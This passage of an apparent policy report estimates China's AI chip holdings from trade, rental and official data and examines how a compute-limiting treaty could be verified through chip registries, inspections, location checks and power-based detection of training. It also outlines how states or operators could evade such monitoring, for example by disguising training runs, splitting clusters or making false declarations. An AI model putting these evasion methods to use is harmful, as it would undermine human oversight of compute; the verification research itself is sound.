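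Nanos and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, found a much larger gap between Taiwan and China. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. They explain that much of this gap arises because Chinese customs record where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it sends the product. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and later to China, China lists it as Taiwanese and Taiwan lists it as an export to Malaysia. Both records are correct, and they would differ in this way even for a legal server.

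The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which export controls don't cover, so Nanos and colleagues looked at prices. Servers from Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues put the value of the suspicious trade in 2026 at about $11 billion or more, enough to buy about 620,000 H100e at the price in the Supermicro case.

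High prices are good evidence that the servers contain AI chips, but don't show which ones. Nvidia could legally sell H20s to China until April 2025, and Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth. If Nvidia's partners had assembled less than a fifth of the H20 servers in Malaysia and sent them through Hong Kong, that alone could have produced a gap as large as the one Juniewicz found. In 2026, the United States licensed some H200 sales. Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source of diverted chips, but licensed H200s also pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. To tell legal chips from illegal ones, an investigator would need the model or serial numbers, or a licence to compare with the shipment.

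### Converting 1.5 gigawatts into chips

The largest published figure for diversion also comes from SemiAnalysis. In November 2026, Patel and colleagues wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. They took the figure from SemiAnalysis's commercial model of where AI chips are made and sent, so outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind it.

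Power is an awkward unit for this purpose. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 up to 1,000. A whole data centre uses roughly twice as much as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, because servers, networks and cooling need power too. The number of chips in 1.5 gigawatts therefore depends on the model and on what the figure includes:

| What the 1.5 gigawatts covers | Chips | H100e |
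|---|---|---|
| H100s, whole data centre | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| H100s, chips only | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| B200s, whole data centre | 750,000 | 1.9 million |
| B200s, chips only | 1.5 million | 3.8 million |

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted the figure to "up to 1.5 million" chips, which matches the last row. On that reading, China would have more smuggled compute than Zakaria counted from all sources, including rentals.

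The smallest figure in the table is the easiest to reconcile with other evidence. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e covers only the period to the end of 2025. Adding 620,000 for the suspicious trade in 2026 gives about 1.3 million by late 2026, close to the table's figure for H100s in complete data centres. This is a rough check, because some of the trade may be legal and SemiAnalysis produced both the trade figure and the gigawatt figures.

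### How much does China rent?

Rented chips are the largest item in Zakaria's count and, in his view, the most uncertain. He started with known projects, such as a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle supplies and ByteDance uses, and multiplied the total to allow for unreported rentals. He asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would tell him.

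In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, Cassia King (2026) tried to establish how far off such an estimate could be. She started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left about 16 million. Removing the roughly 5 million used by leading American AI developers, along with other chips that are not for rent, left 9 million that Chinese companies could conceivably be renting. Her lower bound, based on reported deals, is 670,000.

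The upper bound assumes that Chinese customers rent every available chip, so it reflects how little is known rather than a likely value. King thinks the real number is probably near 670,000 if the reports are accurate. But reporters find only some deals, and many are too small to attract attention. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a deal in which Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s in Japan. That is about 37,500 H100e, so it would take 27 deals of this size to reach Zakaria's median.

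Analysts also disagree about what Chinese companies can do with rented chips. Distance does not seem to prevent large training runs, since the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Zakaria thought that delays over long distances would prevent such runs. A reader of his article replied that distance should not be a barrier, and that restrictions on sending Chinese user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

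For a compute limit, though, it matters whether chips are rented or owned. The United States could cut off access to rented chips almost immediately, as Patel and colleagues point out. Once the remote-access rule of November 2026 applies to existing customers, data centres will also have to find out which Chinese companies they serve. Rentals could then become the best documented part of China's compute, if operators report honestly and Chinese companies don't move to small sites below the threshold.

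### Ownership, customs records and China's own total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a much lower figure for China than ChinaTalk does. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips by computing power at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million H100e. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. Zakaria's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to about 1.16 million, but he took most of them from Epoch AI, so they don't independently confirm its estimate.

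Epoch AI's customs-based estimate is about twice as high. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so Epoch AI used trade records to trace shipments from there and added the chips that China makes itself. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the compute acquired since 2022 at about 10%, compared with 72% for the United States. China's share of the number of chips is higher, at 18% (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), because Chinese buyers rely more on slower chips.

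The gap between 5% and 10% is about the size one would expect if customs records include most smuggled chips. Smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points, using Epoch AI's own median, and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei would add another 1. The comparison is loose because the two estimates cover different periods, but it supports a figure of around 2 million H100e inside China.

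The Chinese government has published a total of its own. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech from March 2026, on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025. An exaFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s. The reader's summary gives no number format, and the format changes the answer:

*16-bit: 1.59 × 10^21 ÷ 989 trillion = 1.6 million H100e*

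*8-bit: 1.59 × 10^21 ÷ 1,979 trillion = 800,000 H100e*

The official total is more likely to refer to 16-bit arithmetic than to 8-bit or 32-bit. At 8 bits, it would be smaller than Zakaria's figure for Chinese-made chips alone, though it should also include 1.5 million H20s and the other imports. At ordinary 32-bit precision, where an H100 reaches only 67 trillion FLOP/s, it would imply 24 million H100e, more than the whole world had.

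At 16-bit precision, the official total is 12% below the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria's count places inside China. This supports his estimate better than the demand-side count does, because Chinese officials did not depend on American analysts' assumptions. They could have included smuggled chips, since selling them is legal in China. But outsiders cannot check the total, and a government under a compute limit would have a reason to understate it. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treated an earlier set of figures, which covered only verified Chinese systems, as a lower bound because information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce, which makes all these estimates difficult.

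### A forecast for 2026 compared with events

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate of smuggling, also forecast how much compute China would acquire in 2026. He expected the equivalent of 320,000 B300s, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be legally imported H200s and 25% Huawei chips, with smuggling and illegal production abroad making up the rest. At 2.5 H100e per B300, his total is about 800,000 H100e, which allows a comparison with later estimates:

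| Source | Forecast, H100e | Later estimate, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000 | 40,000 by early November |
| Huawei chips | 200,000 | 880,000 for the full year |
| Smuggling and illegal production abroad | 120,000 | Up to about 620,000 |
| Total | 800,000 | 920,000 to 1.54 million |

The figure of 40,000 H200s is Grunewald's estimate from November. He had expected about twelve times as many. US approval did not lead to large deliveries, and ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* cites a Reuters report that sales stalled repeatedly or shrank after approval. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* described Nvidia's share of the Chinese market as zero.

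He underestimated Huawei's output by even more in absolute terms. Epoch AI's estimate is more than four times his forecast, largely because Huawei found ways around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. The smuggling figure is an upper estimate that treats all the suspicious trade in 2026 as restricted chips.

His errors largely cancelled out. Without smuggling, the later estimates add up to 920,000 H100e, 15% above his forecast. With all the suspicious trade included, they reach 1.54 million, just above the top of his range. An estimate of a national total can therefore look accurate even when the analyst is wrong about where the chips come from. This matters to enforcers because each source calls for a different response. A government that believed the forecast would have concentrated on H200 licences, when Huawei's memory supply was far more important.

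The forecast also left out rented compute. Grunewald expected one cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Southeast Asia to reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents by summer 2026, almost as much as he expected China to acquire in that whole year.

### The error an enforcer has to accept

Suppose a treaty capped China's compute at 2 million H100e, including rented chips, and outsiders had to check compliance with the methods described here. ChinaTalk's median estimate is about 1.6 times the low end of its range. If that ratio held, the median would have to reach 3.2 million before the low end passed the cap. China could therefore exceed the cap by about 1.2 million H100e, or about 70% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, before outsiders could be confident of a violation.

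Leaving out rentals would not reduce the uncertainty much. The median estimate for chips inside China is 1.8 million H100e, with a range of about 1.15 to 3 million if the low and high ends are added in the same way, so the median is again about 1.6 times the low end. Counting only legal imports and Chinese-made chips would give a narrower range, but it would omit the chips that a government breaking the limit would most want to hide.

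Better information about foreign data centres would reduce the uncertainty more. Smuggled and rented chips account for about 85% of the gap between ChinaTalk's median and the top of its range. If cloud companies reported exactly how much they rented to Chinese customers, the top would fall from 4.8 million to about 4 million. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from smuggling, where the detection rate is still a guess.

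Even with an error of this size, China had far less compute than the United States on all of these estimates except King's extreme upper bound for rentals, because 4.8 million H100e is less than a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2025. An outsider could say with some confidence that China was above a cap of 1 million H100e or below one of 6 million. For a cap between about 2 and 5 million, the evidence is too weak to establish whether China was above or below it.

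National estimates are of little use for enforcing a ceiling on individual training runs. Training one of the largest models, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, takes roughly 160,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The 1.2 million H100e that could escape notice under the hypothetical cap would be enough for seven such runs at once, or for 75,000 groups of 16 chips under the draft treaty's rule for small clusters.

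## How would chips be counted under an international agreement?

Outside analysts could miss more than a million H100e in China because they cannot read Chinese companies' records or enter their data centres. Inspectors under an agreement could do both. They would check a country's chips much as an auditor checks a warehouse, by working out from the records how many should be there and then counting:

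*opening stock + production + imports − exports − destroyed chips = chips that inspectors should find*

If a country starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, makes 200,000, imports 50,000, exports 30,000 and destroys 20,000, it should end it with 1,200,000. If inspectors find only 1,188,000, the government has to explain what happened to the other 12,000.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the chips on a register were missing, a random sample of 300 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). The method fails if an operator can move chips from a site that inspectors have just left to the one they will visit next. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would therefore require 14 days' notice and approval for every transfer.

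The balance reveals only chips that go missing after someone has declared them. If a government leaves a chip out of its opening stock, that chip is in neither the records nor the count, so the two still match.

### The comparison with nuclear material

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likens a chip registry to nuclear material accounting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, uses this kind of accounting. It also checks that a country's declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is there, and complete, meaning that the country has no undeclared material. Baker and colleagues adapt both tests for AI.

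The IAEA calls the difference between the records and the physical count "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, even if nobody has taken any material, because plants cannot measure powders and liquids exactly and some material sticks to pipes and filters. Inspectors check whether measurement error could explain the difference. They also compare it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error equals 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

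The IAEA therefore uses tamper-evident cameras in addition to the balance, and inspects plants during construction for hidden rooms and pipes, as Baker and colleagues describe. If its findings are still unclear, it can have the plant's whole inventory counted again, which is slow and expensive.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium in one respect. They are whole objects with serial numbers, so an honest balance should close exactly, and any gap means a clerical error, a theft or a diversion. In other respects they are harder to control:

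- There are tens of millions of them, and a chip gives off no radiation that could help someone find it. Scher and Thiergart expect lost chips to be hard to tell from other computers at a distance.
- Nearly all of them do ordinary commercial work. Undeclared plutonium is a violation in itself, whereas the draft treaty would let anyone keep a few chips unmonitored.
- A significant quantity of plutonium stays at 8 kilograms. The number of chips needed for a given AI capability falls every year as chips and algorithms improve.

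Because of these improvements, Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will later become cheap.

### How accurate the count must be

The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If inspectors lost track of 1% of that, the missing 200,000 H100e could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, slightly more than it takes to train one of the largest models. If the stock has kept growing at the 2.6-fold annual rate Epoch AI found, it is now about 50 million H100e. A 1% error would then be 500,000 H100e, which could perform about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in the same 90 days, enough to train three of the largest models at once.

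How much error an agreement can tolerate in its chip count depends on its compute ceiling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, between those of the draft treaty and Aguirre's proposal. The table shows how many missing chips could reach each ceiling in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Ceiling on a training run | H100e needed | Share of 50 million |
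|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 325 | 0.00065% |
| 10^25 FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 3,250 | 0.0065% |
| 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre) | 325,000 | 0.65% |

The missing chips matter only if one party holds them and can make them work together. Even so, nobody could count 50 million chips to within 325. Under the lowest ceiling, a count could rule out only large violations, and the agreement would have to depend on searches, informants and restrictions on research to deal with small ones.

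### Production reports and registries

New chips are the easiest to track because, by Scher and Thiergart's count, fewer than 20 factories make leading AI chips. The draft treaty would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. Reports from Huawei's and SMIC's factories would replace the estimates outsiders now rely on, if inspectors could check the reports against the wafers and memory entering the factories.

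Koopmanschap and Barten consider this part of the problem solvable today, because a factory able to make leading AI chips would be too large and complex to hide. Smaller factories might become useful for cheating as the compute needed for a violation fell, but they would still be easier to find than a data centre of the corresponding size.

A registry then records who owns each chip and where it is. Under the draft treaty, each country would list the location, type, quantity and available serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the treaty's size limit, along with the connections between them. It would update the list at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until officials had overseen their destruction and issued a certificate. Without this rule, an operator could write off 1,000 good chips as defective and move them elsewhere. For the same reason, the draft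 bans salvaging and reselling parts without permission.

### Inspections and location checks

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long various tools would take to put into use. They rated the technical feasibility of all six tools in the table as high, assuming governments were committed to making them work.

| Tool | What it establishes | Time needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and location registry | Which chips a country admits to having | Under 1 year | Usable now, but no global registry exists |
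| Counting chips and checking serial numbers | Declared chips are present | Under 1 year | Usable now with access |
| Joint monitoring of entrances | Declared chips have not left | Under 2 years | Used in nuclear arms control |
| Tamper-evident chips | Nobody has altered the chips | 1–5 years | Needs development |
| Location checks by signal timing | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years | Design, for use against states |
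| Satellite images | Where large data centres may be | Under 1 year | In use |

Location checks work because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server within two milliseconds, it can be at most 300 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location, though not to a particular building.

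The chip signs its answer with a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware. Anyone who extracts the key can use another device near the server to answer in the chip's place while the real chip runs somewhere else. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable state. Baker and colleagues are also sceptical, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware security technologies. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

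Putting each existing chip or server in a tamper-proof box with a small security processor would be cheaper. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a device would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Installers would need physical access to the chips, so this method could not help find chips that were already hidden.

For now, an agreement would have to rely on inspectors visiting data centres and counting chips. Baker and colleagues note that a cap on the number of chips needs only declarations of ownership and a search for undeclared clusters. Inspectors would not have to learn what the chips were doing.

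### Chips sold before any registry existed

Inspectors would have to use old records to work out how many chips existed when the agreement began. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a "census" based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to show how many chips such records can trace to their owners. Of 20.2 million H100e (they write "chips", but the figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100e), 15.7 million belong to identified companies. Another 1.1 million belong to owners in China, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would identify most of these owners and leave about a million H100e unaccounted for.

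That is 5% of the total, enough for six of the largest training runs at once. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it had looked only for the largest sites. Sales records help least with smuggled chips, because they list the first buyer, not the current holder.

Scher and colleagues would start the count with the largest clusters, which hold most of the chips. The time needed to reach their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is calculated assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

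| Clusters larger than | Deadline for registration | Time for a cluster of this size to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 H100e | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls at about the time the smallest cluster in its group could finish a forbidden run. Larger clusters in the same group could finish one before they have to register. One with 9,000 H100e could reach the ceiling in 1.3 days but would not have to register until day 10. The timetable also conflicts with the draft treaty, which requires a full register within 120 days.

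Governments could speed up registration by paying owners to bring in their chips, and by tying essential security updates to software that reports a chip's location. Police could pose as black-market buyers. These methods would work on private owners, but not on a government hiding its own chips.

Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government programmes have bought most of their chips through channels that left records. This is plausible for Nvidia chips, whose maker is outside China. Huawei's records offer less assurance, since the Chinese government could alter or withhold them.

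Estimates of China's stock are uncertain enough that a false opening declaration could hide many chips. If China had 1.8 million H100e on its territory, as ChinaTalk estimates, and declared 1.5 million, the declared figure would still be well within that estimate's range. Inspectors could find every declared chip and the accounts would balance each year, but the undeclared 300,000 H100e could perform 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

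Koopmanschap and Barten treat the search for hidden chips as a task for the start of an agreement, because the hidden stock could not grow if inspectors tracked all new chips. Any hidden chips that inspectors missed would still become more dangerous as algorithms improved.

### Searching for undeclared data centres

Secret AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), partly because it needs relatively few chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100e fits in about 2,000 square metres, but it stands out in satellite images because it needs large cooling towers, which only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling units on a data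 centre with 1,000 H100e look like those on a hospital or supermarket.

Electricity records also become less useful for small sites. AI chips draw a steady load day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load, so inspectors would have to visit some of them to check that nobody had converted them to run AI chips. The records come from grid operators, and in China the state owns the largest ones.

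Random visits could make up for some of this. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States could host a hidden "island" of 16 chips. Each uses at least five times as much electricity as the island would, so the extra load would not stand out. If a secret project used 130 islands, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The result matches a simple calculation over the two years that the paper allows for a covert training run:

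*3.0 × 235,000 sites ÷ 130 islands = about 5,400 inspections, or 2,700 a year*

Finding one island would expose the project, even if the other 129 stayed hidden. But the method depends on the project needing many sites. If better algorithms let the project succeed with three islands, inspectors would have to visit about 148,000 sites for the same 95% chance of finding one.

### How large could a secret project be?

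Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Such a facility could perform between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. A facility with 100,000 H100e could train one of today's largest models in about five months. They expect a million H100e to remain unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

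A state could also divide the chips among several sites. Scher and Thiergart think it could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and twenty clusters would hold 100,000 chips. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but a government willing to break a treaty could easily afford to pay 30% more.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers hiding a data centre on the seabed. One with 100,000 H100e might be impossible to see once it was running, but satellites could spot the fabrication yards and cable-laying ships needed to build it. Underground sites would be easier to maintain, and ordinary industrial buildings easier still, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention.

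All of these estimates come from public research. The claim that satellites can find data centres above about 10,000 H100e is based on a single study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centres.

They could also learn about a project from the people working on it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding the people who build and maintain data centres. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. But a state can vet and watch a small team, and the team can shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

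### Objections on sovereignty, secrecy and cost

Governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into data centres on their territory. Supporters of an agreement point to START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Most AI chips belong to private companies, but the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states can extend treaty duties to private industry.

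Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, would need a separate arrangement because many states do not recognise it. It already accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. These precedents show that governments can accept inspections when they want an agreement, but they do not show that governments would want this one. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that legal and political obstacles may arise before technical ones.

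A stronger objection is that the information a state gives to prove compliance can make it less secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency–security trade-off in *Verification for International AI Governance*. For example, an enemy could use a register of data centres as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that a list of chips reveals much less than the models and data on them would.

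This reply works better for commercial data centres than for military or intelligence sites, where inspectors might see secrets unrelated to the chips. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities. A government that ignored this advice would have to admit inspectors or leave the chips there uncounted.

The cost depends mainly on how small a cluster inspectors have to find. Aarne and Petrie expect a registry to be cheap enough to cover even fairly small holdings. Owners of small clusters could move them into monitored data centres and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The 2,700 random inspections a year in the American example are about 11 each working day, a modest programme for a large country. Finding three islands instead of 130 would take about 300 inspections each working day for two years.

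## Can inspectors tell training from serving users?

Most chips that serve users can also train models, so an agreement that lets a country run a large AI service leaves it with a large capacity for training. Inspectors therefore have to find out whether the chips in a data centre are training models or serving users, as well as count them.

### Turning a service into a training cluster

ChinaTalk's estimate from demand puts 431,000 H100e behind Chinese AI services. If the operators stopped serving users and trained a model for 90 days instead, those chips could perform:

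*431,000 chips × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 40% utilisation × 7.8 million seconds = 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP*

That is more than two and a half times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used in one of the largest known training runs. Until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report any run above 10^26 FLOP (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The fleet could reach 13 times that threshold, and 1,300 times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

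In practice the operators would get less. Many inference chips are in sites too small for a large training run, the links between sites are slow, and some chips are too slow at arithmetic to be worth using. Suppose half the fleet is in suitable sites, a quarter of those chips are good only for inference, and training across several sites takes 30% more compute. About 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP would remain, three quarters of the compute used in one of the largest runs.

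Converting the inference chips to training also need not interrupt the service, because by ChinaTalk's estimate they are idle 45% of the time. Those idle hours alone could supply 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or 1.7 × 10^26 after the same discounts.

### How the two workloads differ

A training step has three phases, which Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) describe in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. In the forward pass, the model processes a piece of training data. The backward pass calculates how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The optimiser update then changes the parameters. A model that answers users runs only forward passes.

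Chips keep different data in memory when training than when serving users. To serve users, they store the model's parameters and some working data for each open conversation. To train, they also store the optimiser's records and a gradient, which has one number per parameter showing which way to change it. When the chips update the parameters during training, they mostly move data in and out of memory and do little arithmetic, so their power draw briefly drops.

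Communication differs even more between training and serving users. Chips in a training run must combine their gradients at every step. The gradient for a model with 70 billion parameters is 140 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. A user's question and its answer usually total a few thousand bytes.

In a large training run, all the chips work in step. They compute, then exchange results, about once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) contrasts this with a chatbot service, where requests join and leave the queue all the time and the power draw has no steady rhythm. But other inference, such as running a model over a large file of documents, can produce a cycle much like that of training.

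### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to tell from serving users, because a large part of it is inference. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. When the model generates these attempts, it does the same arithmetic as when it answers a user.

Suppose a developer trains on one attempt in four. For every four tokens written, writing takes eight operations per parameter (two per token) and training takes six, so writing accounts for 57% of the operations. Writing also uses the chips less efficiently, because they wait for data from memory. If utilisation is 10% during writing and 40% during training, writing takes 84% of the chip time.

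An inspector who checked chips at random during such a run would mostly find them doing inference. The chips that generate the attempts also need little networking, since they send out text and only occasionally receive a new copy of the parameters. To recognise the run as training, the inspector would need records showing whether the text went to users or was used to train the model.

The rules also have to define which computation counts toward a limit. The draft treaty limits post-training, which includes reinforcement learning on a finished model, to 10^23 FLOP. If only the updates counted, a developer in this example could perform 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP in total and stay within the limit.

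### Re-running declared work

The fullest scheme for checking what chips have done comes from Baker and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. The operator declares each workload, including the model, the code, the data and how heavily it used the chips.
2. The operator keeps records. For training these are snapshots of the model at intervals, and for a public service they are users' prompts, the model's outputs and any random numbers that shaped them.
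3. Inspectors pick parts of the records at random and run them again on chips that both sides trust. They repeat the training between two neighbouring snapshots, or feed the declared model the same prompts.
4. Inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with everything the cluster could have done in that time.

The third step requires only a small random sample of outputs, as with serial numbers. If a declaration were false for 1% of outputs, a sample of 300 would probably expose it. Training records need extra tests, because someone might construct a record that reproduces correctly without having done the declared training. One test checks that the training data came in a random order the operator could not choose. This test does not work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training, so inspectors would have to examine how the operator generated that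 data.

Even when an operator reports its work honestly, inspectors who rerun it rarely get exactly the same results. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In some models, the other requests in a batch also affect which part of the model handles a given request. Baker and colleagues propose removing these differences by recording the random numbers used, rerunning whole batches and using whole-number arithmetic.

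*DiFR* (2025) allows for the differences and tests whether they are small enough to be rounding or large enough to mean that the operator ran another model or used other settings. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses this kind of test to detect stolen parameters being sent out of a data centre hidden in the model's answers. The test's false-positive rate was 0.01% on a model with 30 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 of every million results from an honest operator would fail, so inspectors could not treat a single failure as proof of a violation.

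### Accounting for the rest of the cluster

Re-running a sample can show that the declared work took place, but the operator could also have done work it didn't declare. The fourth step is meant to rule that out, but it is much less precise.

Inspectors can assume that the operator did the declared work as efficiently as possible and treat the remaining chip-hours as unexplained. Suppose they think a well-run service can reach 20% utilisation, and an honest operator reaches only 18%. The declared work then accounts for 90% of the chip-hours. The table shows how much training the unexplained part of a 431,000-chip fleet could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

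| Unexplained share | Training compute, FLOP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075% | 10^24 | Ceiling in the draft treaty |
| 0.75% | 10^25 | Threshold in the EU's AI Act |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10^26 | About 40 times DeepSeek-V3's training |
| 38% | 5 × 10^26 | One of the largest training runs |

Inspectors could rule out a secret training run of the largest size even with an error of 10%. But to enforce the draft treaty's ceiling on a fleet this big, they would have to account for more than 99.9% of its chip-hours.

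Baker and colleagues also suggest estimating the number of operations from physical measurements such as power. This is harder for training, because chips often recalculate intermediate results that would take too much memory to store. If they repeat the whole forward pass, they perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of the six the model requires, and an inspector who expected six could not account for a quarter of the work. The two sides could agree in advance how much repetition to allow, but a generous allowance would leave room for undeclared work. Serving users normally involves no such repetition, so the method suits a public service better than a training cluster.

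Entire workloads can also be duplicates. An operator has little reason to compute the same answer twice, so inspectors would treat many near-identical entries in the records as a warning sign.

### Experiments with power and chip readings

A third kind of accounting checks whether each chip's physical behaviour matches its declared work. Researchers have tested this repeatedly in 2026, with good results on single chips.

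Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of other workloads as training. On the hardest disguised workloads, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The operator also controls software that the readings pass through, so the method would need tamper-resistant hardware to work against a state.

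An outside probe avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 recordings of five seconds each. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on a classifier that had learned only from the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. An additional rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

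Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current only during permitted work and flagged whatever looked different. On one H200 running a small model, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Its weak point is the original recording, because an incomplete one may cause constant alarms and a corrupt one may cause the monitor to miss training with no sign of a fault.

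One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but the same rate across 431,000 chips would produce about 49,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips triggered them at the same time, as would happen during a large training run. Nobody has yet tested this on a real fleet.

A single meter for the whole site would produce far fewer alarms. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With a full day of readings and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 87% of runs that used the best disguise the researchers found. That disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train a small model to the same standard. If the 431,000 chips were split among 43 sites of about 10,000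 each, then at the 0.1% rate inspectors would have to investigate about 16 false alarms a year.

The simulated run was the main job at its site, though, with 90% of the AI workload's peak power, so the result is weak evidence about a run that uses a small part of a large site. The simulation also relies on Kimpson and colleagues' own model of how a public service draws power, because real measurements from whole facilities are proprietary.

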